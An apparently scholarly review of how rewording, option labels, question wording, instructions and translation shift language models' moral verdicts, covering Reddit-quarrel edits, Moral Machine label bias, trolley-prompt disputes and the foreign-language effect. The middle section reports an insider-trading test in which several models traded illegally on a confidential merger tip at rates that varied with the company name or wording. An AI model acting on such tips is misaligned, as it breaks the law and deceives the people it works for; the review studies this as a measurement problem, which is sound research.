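Researchers who reword dilemmas for language models risk changing the facts as well as the wording. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) lists four features that shift people's verdicts: the framing of the outcome, its emotional salience, the relationship between the people involved, and how directly the agent causes the harm. An editor can change the framing and emotional salience through wording alone, but changing either of the other two alters the facts.

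In their study of Reddit quarrels, van Nuenen and Sachdeva used eleven edits: three surface edits, two that changed the narration, and six that added cues about who was to blame. The table gives the share of verdicts that changed after each edit, averaged over the four models.

| Edit | Verdicts changed | Does it leave the moral facts alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Change a trivial detail | 6.9% | Yes, if the detail is trivial in that story |
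| Remove a background sentence | 7.9% | Depends on the sentence |
| Add an irrelevant sentence | 8.1% | Yes |
| Retell in the first person without forum language | 21.3% | Probably |
| Retell in the third person | 27.3% | The events stay, but the source of the account may seem different |
| Narrator expresses guilt | 10.5% | Doubtful |
| Narrator claims innocence | 11.0% | Doubtful |
| Other people blame the narrator | 11.6% | No |
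| Other people support the narrator | 9.1% | No |
| Narrator admits a pattern of such behaviour | 12.1% | No |
| Narrator says the other party often behaves this way | 10.6% | No |

Surface edits are the most likely kind to preserve the facts. A typical one added that the weather had been unusually warm for the season. But in a post about body image, the edit deleted the sentence giving the narrator's height, age and weight, which could easily matter in a quarrel about someone's body. At least three of the four models changed their verdicts.

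The cues about blame are the hardest to count as mere rewording, because most of them add evidence about the people involved. Some of these edits also removed evidence. In one post, the edit replaced the narrator's statement that they had felt bad for blowing up with a claim that the reaction was justified. A reader who then blames the narrator more may be responding to the missing remorse.

Even a large change in a model's answers can be reasonable if the facts have changed. In *ABHBench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models dilemmas about androids. GPT-4.1 always chose to sacrifice an android to save a human, but agreed in only 5.1 percent of its answers to kill one for information vital to human safety. Li and colleagues interpret such reversals as a sign that the models' moral reasoning is context-sensitive rather than principled. But killing an android for information resembles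 pushing a man off a bridge, which many people refuse to do even though they would divert a trolley.

Changes of narrator are the hardest to classify. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's paper gives a slightly abridged example about a gaming chair that the narrator received from a former boyfriend.

| Original post | Third-person version |
|---|---|
| "I dated my ex for around 7 months" | "The main person dated their partner for around 7 months" |
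| "he gave me his old gaming chair cuz I needed one" | "their partner gave the main person an old gaming chair" |
| "after we broke up he said keep the chair" | "the partner told the main person to keep the chair" |

The third-person version in the example omits the break-up and the narrator's need for a chair, as well as the narrator's voice. The break-up is relevant to who is entitled to the chair. If the boyfriend said "keep the chair" after they separated, he confirmed the gift when he had good reason to ask for it back.

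### How the edits changed the verdicts

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used posts from January to March 2025, so that the models were less likely to have seen them in training. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote all the edited versions. The four judging models then gave 129,156 verdicts on them.

Surface edits changed 7.5 percent of verdicts, probably somewhat more than chance alone would, and retellings changed 24.3 percent. The changes from surface edits were concentrated in a subset of posts. No surface edit changed any verdict on 59 percent of posts. With three edits and four models, that figure would have been about 39 percent if the changes had been independent. About 38 percent of posts were stable under surface edits but flipped after a retelling.

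How often verdicts flipped depended strongly on the original verdict. The rate was 8.9 percent when only the other party was at fault, 29.8 percent when only the narrator was, 50.6 percent for "everyone at fault" and 54.0 percent for "no one at fault". These rates conflict with other figures in the paper. "Other party at fault" made up 55.6 percent of the original verdicts, so if all the others had flipped at 29.8 percent or more, the overall rate would have been at least 18 percent, but it was 12.4 percent. The paper also gives the rate for "no one at fault" as 30.2 percent elsewhere. The order of the categories is more believable than the exact rates, since posts that drew mixed verdicts on repeated runs also flipped more often after edits.

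The result for retellings has a more serious problem. The original posts were already in the first person, so the first-person edit did not change the narrator. It removed references to Reddit and replaced the forum's usual closing question with one such as "Am I at fault?" Even so, it changed 21.3 percent of verdicts, compared with 27.3 percent for the third-person edit.

The instructions and answer labels also changed. For the original posts, models had to decide whether the narrator was "the asshole", and for the retold ones, they chose among labels for who was at fault. People respond differently to such terms. In *Wording effects in moral judgments*, O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010) gave online participants fifteen stories and found that they were more willing to call an act wrong or inappropriate than forbidden or blameworthy. In a separate experiment, Van Nuenen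 and Sachdeva found that changing only the instructions altered more than a fifth of verdicts. They conclude from the retellings that models treat narrative perspective as morally informative, but much of the 24.3 percent could come from the new question and labels.

Researchers can change the viewpoint without editing the story. In one experiment, *Synthetic Socratic Debates* told two models to imagine being either the narrator or the narrator's opponent. On a score that is higher when a model blames the narrator less, both models averaged about 2.7 as outside judges, 3.3 and 3.8 as the narrator, and 1.8 and 2.3 as the opponent. The text of the story cannot explain these differences. But unlike a neutral retelling, the instruction gave the models a side to take, so the experiment provides little evidence about third-person narration.

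Cues about blame changed 10.8 percent of verdicts. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva added cues meant to incriminate the narrator, 1,931 verdicts moved from clearing the narrator to blaming them and 601 moved the other way. Cues meant to help the narrator also moved more verdicts towards blame (1,404) than away from it (938). The narrator's claim of innocence in particular backfired, as it had in the tea story. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest that models discount self-defence and treat self-criticism as honest. People might well do the same, but the experiment had no human participants for comparison.

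A low flip rate also doesn't show that a model has understood the story, because a model that ignored small changes in meaning would have one too. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes a test for this. In earlier research, GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios had correlated at 0.95 with people's. The new test used some of those scenarios with a few words changed to alter the meaning. A model fails this test if it gives the same answer to both versions. The researchers predicted that the edits would move people's ratings more than models'.

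### Larger effects in an insider-trading test

Another experiment found that superficial edits could almost completely reverse some models' behaviour. It used a scenario that Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues had designed to study deception. A model acts as a trading agent for a company in financial trouble, receives a tip about an upcoming merger, and decides whether to trade on it illegally. The experimenters compared the published text with 36 variants that changed names, wording, punctuation or the entire text. They ran each variant 300 times on seven models released in 2024 and 2025.

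Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B consistently refused to trade. Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek V3.1, Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen3 235B often traded, at rates that depended heavily on the variant. Three of these four models made no illegal trades on one variant but traded illegally 70 to 88 percent of the time on another.

Changes in wording had the largest effects, but changing only the company's name could also alter a model's behavior. Llama 3.3 traded illegally in 77 percent of runs when the company had its original name, WhiteStone. The rate was 43 percent for Meridian Partners, 53 percent for Granite Capital, and 88 percent for Phoenix Asset Management. A company's name is much more clearly morally irrelevant than the choice of who narrates a quarrel. Even if "Phoenix" suggests a company recovering from failure, that wouldn't justify breaking the law.

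The four models that traded did so more often on the published text than on average across the variants. The published text might contain a cue that the variants lack, or the models might have seen the scenario in training, along with descriptions of models that broke the law in it. If they had seen it, the rate on the published text partly reflects memory, and rewording the scenario gives a better estimate of what a model would do in an unfamiliar case.

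### Why the two experiments differ

Chance cannot explain the insider-trading results. With 300 runs, the standard error of a rate is at most 2.9 percentage points. If 37 versions did not really differ, the gap between the highest and lowest rates would typically be about 12 points, but for Llama 3.3 it was 88.7 points.

Part of the contrast comes from how the researchers summarised their data. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva averaged over edits, while the insider-trading figures compare the most extreme variants. For the company names, a rough average can be worked out. Llama 3.3 usually traded when the company had its original name. A single run under one of the other three names would differ from that usual decision 39 percent of the time on average, but 23 percent of reruns under the original name would differ too. The 45-point gap between the most extreme names therefore becomes an average excess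 of about 16 points over chance. That is still larger than the average flip rate for surface edits to the Reddit posts, which was 7.5 percent before any allowance for chance.

After surface edits, 59 percent of the Reddit posts had no verdict flips, while 41 percent had at least one across the three edits and four models. Reporting only the 41 percent would make the posts look far less stable than the 7.5 percent does.

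The number of scenarios probably matters more. The insider-trading experiment used one scenario, on which four of the models were undecided enough for small edits to change their decisions. Most of the Reddit posts got the same verdict nearly every time, so edits had little chance of changing it. But individual posts could be very unstable. On the tea story, 26 of the 44 verdicts on edited versions (59 percent) differed from the original verdicts, compared with 12.4 percent across all posts. An experiment on that story alone would have produced results closer to those of the insider-trading experiment.

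The size of the edits is a weaker explanation, because changing the company names had a large effect on Llama 3.3 but altered only a few words. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's surface edits changed no more than a sentence or so, while some of the insider-trading variants rewrote everything, which gives a model more to respond to. In one rewrite, the merger became an acquisition, the loss on the stock rose from 7 to 8 percent, and the announcement was now due the next day, which could make the tip seem more valuable.

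The two experiments had no models in common, so differences between models could also contribute. Delaflor, Delgado Solorzano and Toxtli (2025) tested 24 models from 2024 or earlier on 70 vignettes in *Can We Trust Them?* Among the versions trained to follow instructions, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 changed 3 percent of its answers after edits, and Llama 2 of the same size changed 53 percent. These figures combine rewording with changes to the setting, the people involved and the values emphasised. Even the paper's example of pure rewording is doubtful, because it replaces a decision about how to allocate resources with one about the criteria for allocating them. The study does suggest that some models are much more sensitive to edits than others.

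The Reddit results, however, do not fit a general difference in sensitivity. Earlier DeepSeek and Qwen models changed 8.2 and 7.6 percent of their verdicts after surface edits, only slightly more than GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the insider-trading scenario, newer models from the same two developers were unstable, while the Claude and GPT models always refused to trade illegally. When a model refuses in every version, the test cannot show which edits would change its answer in a less clear-cut case. The model's stability may therefore be specific to insider trading, perhaps because its developers trained it to refuse obvious crimes.

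The tasks also differ in what the model has to do. In the Reddit test it judges someone else's behaviour, while in the insider-trading test it chooses an action under pressure. Neither experiment isolates the effect of this difference. To do so, researchers could give the same models many scenarios of both types, apply the same edits, and report the average effect alongside the largest one. Until someone does, the number of scenarios and the choice of statistic are the best-supported explanations, because both have measurable effects in the existing data.

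### When another model writes the new version

A model that rewrites a dilemma can change facts it was told to keep. In the audit of 100 versions that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote for van Nuenen and Sachdeva, both reviewers passed 94 overall, but one found unintended changes in 19 versions and the other in 8. They agreed on only 75 of the 100, which means that one version was flagged by both reviewers and 26 by at least one. Some versions therefore passed overall even though a reviewer had found an unintended change in them.

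The paper describes the reviewers' disagreements as minor, involving shifts in tone, awkwardly placed sentences and details that didn't fit. Minor changes may still explain the surface results. If a quarter of the surface edits contained an unintended change, and a quarter of those changed a verdict, they would account for about 6 of the 7.5 percentage points. Unintended changes are less likely to explain most of the flips after retellings, because about half of the faulty versions would have to change the verdict. But retelling a whole post gives the rewriter more chances to make mistakes than adding one sentence about the weather, and the audit gives no separate error rate for retellings.

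Having several models judge the same edited text does not remove this problem. If Gemini dropped the break-up from the story about the chair, all four judges would read a story without it. Their verdicts could change together, which would look like strong evidence that models in general react to narration. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva kept Gemini out of the group of judges, so no model judged its own writing, but this does not restore any facts that Gemini left out of the edited text.

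Newer models might make fewer errors. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Terra to rewrite people's replies to posts from the same forum in a more receptive tone without changing their verdicts, and it succeeded in keeping the verdict in 97.9 percent of cases. The success rate would probably be lower for rewritten dilemmas, because keeping every relevant detail of a long quarrel is harder than keeping an explicit verdict.

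A control condition would help separate the effect of narration from the effect of rewriting. Researchers could have the same model paraphrase each post in the first person, keeping the forum's language and leaving the question and labels unchanged. Flips on this version would show how much a full rewrite alone changes the verdicts. They could then retell the paraphrase in the third person, with the same question, and have a person check both versions against a list of the facts in the original. Using two rewriting models would also show whether the result depends on which model does the rewriting.

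Nobody appears to have repeated either main experiment on models released in 2026. Isley and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash on posts from the forum, but mainly to study whether measures of flattery penalise a considerate tone. Li and colleagues published in 2026, but their models date from 2024 and 2025. Current models may therefore have higher or lower flip rates than GPT-4.1 and its contemporaries.

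## Changing the answer options, the question and the instructions

A researcher presenting a dilemma must also label the options, word the question and tell the model how to reply. These choices can change a model's answers even when the story stays the same. New option labels reversed nearly all of one model's apparent moral preferences, and a new prompt raised another model's approval of the same sacrifice from 14 to 100 percent.

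### How a preference for a label can pass for a moral preference

Takemoto's Moral Machine study reported that language models shared several human preferences, such as sparing people over pets. Each dilemma described two outcomes, labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2", and the model had to name the better one. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated the study on 50,000 dilemmas with Llama 2 7B, one of the models Takemoto had tested. The model clearly chose a case in about 80 percent of its replies, and Oh and Demberg dropped the rest, as Takemoto had. Their results were almost identical to his, and the model seemed to favour larger groups, old people, men, fit people and people of high status.

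Oh and Demberg then gave the model the same dilemmas with the options labelled "(A)" and "(B)", and nearly all the preferences reversed. When the model gave a usable answer, it almost always chose (B). But a model that always picks the second option should show no moral preferences, because in a well-designed test each type of character appears in the second option half the time.

The dilemmas were unbalanced. In those about age, choosing Case 1 spared the old 6,385 times and the young only 2,071 times. Oh and Demberg rewrote the program that generated the dilemmas so that each type of character was equally likely to come first. We can use their counts to calculate the AMCEs, the measure from the original Moral Machine study, for a hypothetical model that ignored the story and always chose the same option.

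| Attribute | Always first option, original dilemmas | Always second option, original dilemmas | Always first option, balanced dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young rather than old | −0.51 | +0.51 | 0.00 |
| Human rather than pet | −0.51 | +0.51 | +0.01 |
| Female rather than male | −0.49 | +0.49 | −0.01 |
| More lives rather than fewer | +0.50 | −0.50 | −0.02 |

On the original dilemmas, a model that always chose the first option would seem to favour the old, pets, men and larger groups. A model that always chose the second would seem to value youth about as much as people do (the human score for youth is 0.49).

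A preference for one label doesn't fully explain Takemoto's result for Llama 2, however. With the original labels, the model chose Case 1 in 53 percent of its valid answers and Case 2 in 47 percent. About 75 percent of the dilemmas on gender put the men's survival under Case 1. If the model leaned towards Case 1 equally in every type of dilemma, its apparent preference for men would be only

(0.53 − 0.47) × (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.03.

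*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2025), which includes the earlier Llama 2 results, reports that the preference was larger than 0.1. Either the model leaned more strongly towards Case 1 in the gender dilemmas, or it also responded to the characters.

Bin Ahmad and Takemoto extended the original study to 52 models, using the same labels and the same method of generating dilemmas. If their dilemmas had the same imbalance, that could explain some odd results. Two small Google models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, scored about 0.6 for sparing humans over pets but −0.4 for sparing more lives. Few moral views favour people over pets and also smaller groups over larger ones, but a model that usually chose the second option would get similar scores.

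The imbalance could also partly explain the finding that larger open models match people more closely. Smaller models may depend more on labels, which would move their scores away from human ones for reasons unrelated to morality. Running the same models on balanced dilemmas would show whether this happened.

### What remained after rebalancing

Oh and Demberg ran their balanced dilemmas on eight models. Two versions of OLMo, a small open model, chose Case 2 in 99 and 96 percent of dilemmas, and their scores were close to zero on many attributes. Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-3.5 and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 still showed preferences on several attributes, though many of these differed from the ones Takemoto reported. GPT-4 also chose Case 2 more often than Case 1 (59 percent against 33). Balancing prevents a bias toward Case 2 from creating a false preference in the average, but single verdicts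 can still depend on which group comes second.

To test how much single verdicts depended on format, they gave four open models every dilemma in sixteen formats, combining eight layouts with the two sets of labels. The table shows how often a model's choice differed from its choice in the original format.

| Model | Labels swapped | Outcomes swapped | New separator | "(A)" and "(B)" | Same choice in all 16 formats |
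|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 65% | 52% | 25% | 53% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 10% | 78% | 12% | 38% | 0.01% |
| Llama 3 8B | 39% | 43% | 28% | 36% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 37% | 19% | 11% | 20% | 12.6% |

The first two columns help separate a preference for a label from a preference for a position. Swapping the labels puts "Case 2" before "Case 1" but leaves the outcomes in place, while swapping the outcomes leaves the labels in place. Mistral rarely changed its choice when only the labels moved and usually did when the outcomes moved, which suggests that it favoured a position. Oh and Demberg attribute Mistral's results to a preference for a label, but such a preference would have changed its choices in both conditions.

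Some of the changes are probably due to chance, because the models sampled their answers at a temperature of 0.6. Oh and Demberg do not report how often a model changed its choice when it was given the same prompt again. For Llama 3.1 70B, four unrelated edits each changed between 10.9 and 11.7 percent of choices: two new separators, a question mark at the end of the instruction, and a ban on starting the reply with "I". Such similar rates suggest that much of the change was random. Swapping the labels or the outcomes changed clearly more choices than these edits did.

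For each attribute, Oh and Demberg also selected about 1,000 dilemmas in which the two groups differed only in that attribute. They counted a choice as unstable unless the model gave the same answer to the original prompt and to a variant under both sets of labels. Llama 3.1 70B's choices were unstable in 16 percent of dilemmas between humans and pets and in 22 percent of those between more and fewer lives. The figure was 45 percent for social status, 59 percent for both age and fitness, and 70 percent for gender.

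The paper treats disagreement rates near 50 percent as a sign of guessing, but three random choices between two options don't all match 75 percent of the time. By that standard, the model was close to guessing only on gender. Its preferences for humans and for larger groups mostly held when the format changed. Instability on gender isn't necessarily a fault, because a model with no preference between men and women still has to pick one and can't answer that the two outcomes are equally bad.

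Models might also have given unstable answers because they misunderstood the task. Oh and Demberg tested this with items in which one outcome killed people and the other killed nobody. Averaged over the layouts, Llama 3.1 70B chose correctly 99 percent of the time with case labels and 94 percent with letters. Llama 2 7B was correct 90 percent of the time with case labels but only 51 percent with letters, which is about chance. Its reversed preferences under "(A)" and "(B)" are therefore not evidence about its moral judgments.

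### "Should I" and "is it permissible"

A dispute about whether reasoning makes language models more utilitarian centred on the wording of the question. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl claimed in 2025 that it does. They compared GPT-4o, which answers directly, with o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model that works through a problem before answering. In both the switch and footbridge cases, o1-mini more often accepted sacrificing one person to save several. Their prompt for the switch case named the trolley problem without describing it and asked "Should I pull the lever?" The model had to answer yes or no and say how many people would die.

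Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated the experiment in March 2026. OpenAI had retired o1-mini by then, so he tested two later reasoning models, o3-mini and o3, alongside GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. He also wrote three variations of the prompt. One reversed "Yes or No" to "No or Yes", one described the case instead of naming it, and one asked "Is it morally permissible to pull the lever?" Each model answered each version 100 times. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers in the switch case.

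| Prompt | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | o3-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14 | 100 | 100 | 86 |
| "No or Yes" | 14 | 88 | 100 | 94 |
| Case described | 100 | 100 | 100 | 94 |
| "Permissible" | 99 | 100 | 100 | 97 |

On the original prompt, GPT-4o answered yes 14 times and no 17 times, gave no clear answer 48 times and refused 21 times. Himmelreich concludes that the wording "should I" sounded like a request for advice and triggered safety refusals, which hid a utilitarian tendency in the model.

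His results support only part of this explanation. The version that described the case also asked "should I", yet GPT-4o said yes every time, so a request for advice cannot be enough to make the model refuse. Refusals also cannot account for the whole difference. Even if all 69 unclear answers and refusals were counted as approvals, the total would be 83, because the other 17 answers were "no". Describing the case must have changed some of the verdicts as well.

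Asking whether an action is permissible is different from asking whether someone should do it, though Himmelreich treats the versions as equivalent in meaning. Someone who finds both pulling the lever and leaving it alone acceptable can call pulling it permissible without advising it. A utilitarian would say that one ought to pull it. GPT-4o's 100 percent on the described case is therefore better evidence of a utilitarian verdict than its 99 percent on the permissibility question.

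Yes/no questions also make a model that tends to say yes look utilitarian, because "yes" always means accepting the sacrifice in these dilemmas. GPT-4o-mini said yes in the switch case even when Himmelreich reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no". Its approval also fell from 100 to 88 percent when "no" came first. Himmelreich uses this model as a counterexample to Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl because it approved every time without a separate reasoning step, but a bias towards "yes" makes the counterexample weak.

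GPT-4o's answers to the described switch case are a stronger counterexample. The model always approved of pulling the lever but never of pushing the man off the footbridge, so it wasn't simply answering yes. Researchers can check for a bias toward yes by also asking whether one should leave the lever alone. A model that approves of pulling it should answer no.

### The footbridge case and the original claim

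Himmelreich's results for the footbridge case varied more. The table shows the percentage of "yes" answers and, in brackets, the percentage of refusals where he reports it for the reasoning models.

| Prompt | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | o3-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 7 | 2 (86) | 5 (55) |
| "No or Yes" | 0 | 0 | 2 (52) | 6 (28) |
| Case described | 0 | 0 | 71 (0) | 43 (30) |
| "Permissible" | 0 | 92 | 53 (0) | 9 |

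Part of Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl's claim still holds. When the prompt described the footbridge case, the reasoning models approved of pushing the man 71 and 43 percent of the time, and the other two models never did. Most of this difference did not appear with the original prompt, because o3-mini and o3 usually refused to answer it.

The question about permissibility gave a different result. GPT-4o-mini approved most often, at 92 percent, and o3's approval rate fell to 9 percent. No version both described the case and asked about permissibility, so the experiment cannot show whether o3 was responding to the description or to the question.

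Their claim about the switch case does not hold, since all four models approved at least 94 percent of the time when the prompt described the case or asked about permissibility. The footbridge results also do not show that reasoning caused the difference. Himmelreich compared four models from one company, the newest from April 2025, and their training may differ in other ways. A better test would run a single model with its reasoning step on and off, using several wordings.

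### Refusals as missing data

Most of the disagreement over GPT-4o in the switch case comes from how researchers treat replies that don't answer the question. On the original prompt, 14 percent of all GPT-4o's replies were approvals. If researchers drop the refusals and unclear replies, as Takemoto did, 14 of the remaining 31 are approvals, or 45 percent. If every dropped reply had been an approval, the figure would be 83 percent. Readers who see only one of these numbers can't tell how much the result depends on replies that contain no verdict.

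Dropping refusals is harmless only if the missing answers would have resembled the ones the model gave. Himmelreich's footbridge results suggest that there may be no fixed answer behind a refusal. When he changed "Yes or No" to "No or Yes", o3-mini's refusals fell from 86 to 52 percent and its "no" answers rose from 12 to 46 percent. Approval stayed at 2 percent, so the refusals seemed to have replaced disapproval. But when he described the case, the refusals disappeared and 71 percent of the answers were approvals.

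Forcing a model to answer can produce choices that reflect the option labels rather than the people in the dilemma. In one layout, Oh and Demberg told models never to start a reply with "I", to prevent answers such as "I cannot choose". With the options labelled by letters, Llama 2 7B then chose (B) in every valid answer, and 97 percent of its choices differed from those in the original format.

Excluding refusals can also remove whole models from a study. Llama 2 13B declined to choose in most dilemmas, so Oh and Demberg left it out of their results. Yet they argue that models that cannot handle such dilemmas should ideally decline. A benchmark that scores only valid choices cannot credit that response, so its developers should at least publish the refusal rate beside the score.

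### An identical prompt nine days later

GPT-4o's answers also changed when the prompt stayed the same. On 5 March 2026, it approved of pulling the lever in 30.3 percent of 1,000 replies to the original prompt. On 14 March, when Himmelreich collected the data for his comparison of wordings, it approved in 14 percent of 100 replies. If the replies were independent, the gap is more than four standard errors, which is too large to be explained by chance. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl had earlier found 41.5 percent approval with the same prompt and the same dated version of the model.

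Himmelreich suggests that OpenAI may have changed its safety filters or other software around the model. OpenAI returns a system fingerprint with each reply, a code that identifies the configuration used. He didn't save these codes, so he couldn't check.

A researcher who tests one wording this week and another next week could mistake such drift for an effect of wording. Himmelreich tested all four wordings on the same day, so drift doesn't explain the difference between 14 and 100 percent. But it complicates his comparison with the original study, because the company may have changed its software between the two studies. Researchers can largely avoid the problem with open models by running a saved copy on their own computers.

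### Verdict first, explanation first or free text

Instructions affect how models judge everyday quarrels as well as trolley cases. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested this separately from their edits to the Reddit posts. In their main experiment, they asked models for a verdict followed by an explanation. In the new one, they asked for the explanation first, moved the instructions into the system message (text that a developer supplies separately from the user's message), or gave the models the post without instructions. Four models judged each of 1,200 original and edited posts in all three ways, giving 14,400 judgments.

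Two sets of instructions that asked for a labelled verdict produced the same verdict only 67.6 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa was 0.55, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The next table shows how often each model's verdict on the 100 unedited posts differed from its verdict in the main experiment.

| Model | Explanation first | System message | No instructions |
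|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21% | 39% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13% | 11% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 27% | 19% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 30% | 21% | 69% |

GPT-4.1 was the most consistent of the four models on identical reruns, but its answers changed the most when the instructions moved to the system message. Consistency in one format therefore does not guarantee consistency in another. Claude's rates of 11 and 13 percent are harder to interpret because its self-disagreement was 6.2 percent across all posts and was probably higher on this sample, which contained more ambiguous cases.

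Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that instructions changed verdicts more than any edit to the posts did. Their sample exaggerates the difference because it underrepresents the most stable verdict category, "other party at fault". They chose equal numbers of posts from four categories, using GPT-4.1's first verdict on each post, so this category made up a quarter of the sample but 55.6 percent of the original verdicts in the full collection.

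Across the verdict-first format and the three new ones, 40.5 percent of "other party at fault" cases received more than one verdict, compared with about 80 percent in each of the other categories. The average is about 71 percent if the four categories count equally, but about 58 percent if "other party at fault" makes up its usual share of cases. The instructions still had a large effect, but these figures can't be fairly compared with the 12.4 percent of verdicts that changed after edits in the main experiment.

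The order of verdict and explanation also affected whom models blamed. They blamed everyone or no one in 20.5 percent of judgments when they explained first, compared with 15.2 percent when they gave the verdict first. Writing about both sides before deciding may make these verdicts more likely, while a model that has already blamed one person may write an explanation to fit that choice.

Moving the instructions to the system message had the opposite effect. Models then blamed exactly one side in 78.8 percent of judgments, compared with 71.0 percent in the verdict-first format. The paper describes the moved instructions as identical, but its published prompts differ in more than position. The system-message version defines the labels more briefly than the explanation-first version. For posts retold in the first person, it also uses "at fault" instead of "in the wrong" in the question about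 the author. Some of the disagreement between these two formats may therefore come from wording.

Reasoning models were not much steadier. Four of them, including o3-mini, changed 19.4 percent of their verdicts overall. Himmelreich had concluded from the switch case that reasoning makes answers more robust. In that case, o3-mini approved of pulling the lever every time in all four versions, but its approval of pushing the man ranged from 2 to 71 percent, and it changed 17.2 percent of its verdicts on the Reddit sample. Its stability in the switch case may only show that the case was easy for it.

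### Turning free text into verdicts

Without instructions, models often offered sympathy and practical advice instead of judging anyone. To compare these replies with the labelled verdicts, van Nuenen and Sachdeva had another model sort them into the same five categories. By that model's classification, 55 percent of verdicts on the unedited posts differed from those in the main experiment. The share of judgments that blamed only the narrator fell from 38.2 to 9.2 percent.

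The coding was too unreliable to take the 55 percent at face value. Two people coded a sample of replies and agreed on 67.8 percent of the 59 that remained after duplicates were removed. The coding model agreed with one of them on 47.5 percent and with the other on 55.9 percent. The model put 40 percent of the replies in the "no verdict" category, while the two people put 15 to 19 percent there.

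Van Nuenen and Sachdeva deliberately included many ambiguous replies in this sample, so the error rate for ordinary replies was probably lower. Even so, some of the apparent changes of verdict must be coding errors. The paper also names GPT-4.1-mini as the coding model in some places and Gemini in others, which would make the coding hard to repeat.

Coders agreed much better on the simpler question of whether a reply blamed the narrator. The two human coders agreed 88.7 percent of the time, and the coding model's kappa with them was between 0.79 and 0.90. Removing the instructions had a clear effect on this measure. In 775 cases, the reply blamed the narrator with the instructions but not without them, while the reverse happened in only 100.

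A forced choice between labelled verdicts gives better evidence of how a model assigns blame when someone demands a judgment. Researchers who want to know what a person would read after describing a quarrel to a chatbot get better evidence from free replies, provided they check the coding by hand.

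## Translating the dilemma

GPT-4 scored 55.68 on the Defining Issues Test in English and 42.39 in Hindi. A faulty translation could cause this gap by changing the dilemma. GPT-4 might also handle Hindi less well than English and miss part of what is at stake. Or the gap could be a real difference in moral judgment, if GPT-4 applies different norms when the dilemma is in Hindi.

These causes should have different effects. A faulty translation should affect everyone who reads it, including fluent speakers. Poor command of the language should affect only less fluent respondents, and it should also lower their scores on tasks unrelated to morality. A difference in norms should still affect answers when the translation is good and the respondent is fluent.

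### The foreign-language effect in people

People sometimes judge a dilemma differently when they read it in a language they learned later in life. Costa, Foucart and colleagues (2014), in *Your Morals Depend on Language*, gave the footbridge case to 317 people in the United States, Korea, France and Israel. Twenty percent of those who read it in their native language said they would push the man, compared with 33 percent of those who read it in a foreign language.

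Some participants read the dilemma in Spanish as a foreign language, and Costa and colleagues considered whether Spanish had called up the more collectivist norms of Spanish-speaking societies. They tested this in a second experiment with 725 students, some native speakers of English and others of Spanish, and used both languages with each group. The table shows the share of students who would push the man.

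| | Read in English | Read in Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Native English speakers | 18% | 40% |
| Native Spanish speakers | 47% | 19% |

Acceptance of the push depended on whether the language was foreign. It was 18.5 percent in the native language and 43.5 percent in the foreign one. Averaged over the two groups, it was about the same in English (32.5 percent) as in Spanish (29.5 percent). If the Spanish translation had made the push sound milder, or if Spanish had brought collectivist norms to mind, both groups would have accepted the push more often in Spanish.

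Students who could not follow the text might have answered at random, which would also have moved acceptance towards 50 percent. About four in five students would have had to guess to raise it from 18 to 44 percent. That much guessing would have cut acceptance in the switch case from 81 percent to about 56, but acceptance in that case was 80 percent in the foreign language. Command of the language still played some part, since the effect was 32 percentage points among students who rated their own proficiency below average and 20 points among the rest.

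Costa and colleagues think that a foreign language dampens emotion and so leaves more room for weighing consequences. It may instead weaken respect for norms, and the footbridge case cannot distinguish the two explanations. The CNI model separates concern for consequences from respect for norms. Suppose that, in this model, students have a sensitivity to consequences of 0.10 and a preference for inaction of 0.50. If their sensitivity to norms falls from 0.82 to 0.24, acceptance of pushing the man rises from 18 to 44 percent, although they care no more about the five workers than before.

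The size of the effect is uncertain. Acceptance rose by 13 percentage points in the first experiment and by 26 in the second. In the second experiment, every student in a classroom got the same language, so differences between classes could have added to the result. On a short logic test, 60 percent of the students working in the foreign language solved at least one of three problems, compared with 47 percent of the others. Costa and colleagues take this as evidence that the foreign-language group understood the material, but it could also mean that the two groups differed from the start.

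The switch case shows little or no effect in other experiments too. Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian (2015) combined three of their own studies in *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment* and found an average difference of 0.11 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval −0.07 to 0.29). They interpret this as no effect, though the interval is also consistent with a small one.

People are also less sure of their moral answers in a foreign language. In *The Impact of Foreign Language on Meta-Reasoning in Moral Decisions* (2026), participants' average confidence in their final answer was 5.28 in the foreign language and 5.66 in their own. Their sense that the answer was right fell about as much in impersonal dilemmas as in personal ones, where the agent harms someone directly. Uncertainty alone therefore poorly explains why using a foreign language affects choices in the footbridge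 case but not in the switch case.

### Translated moral questionnaires

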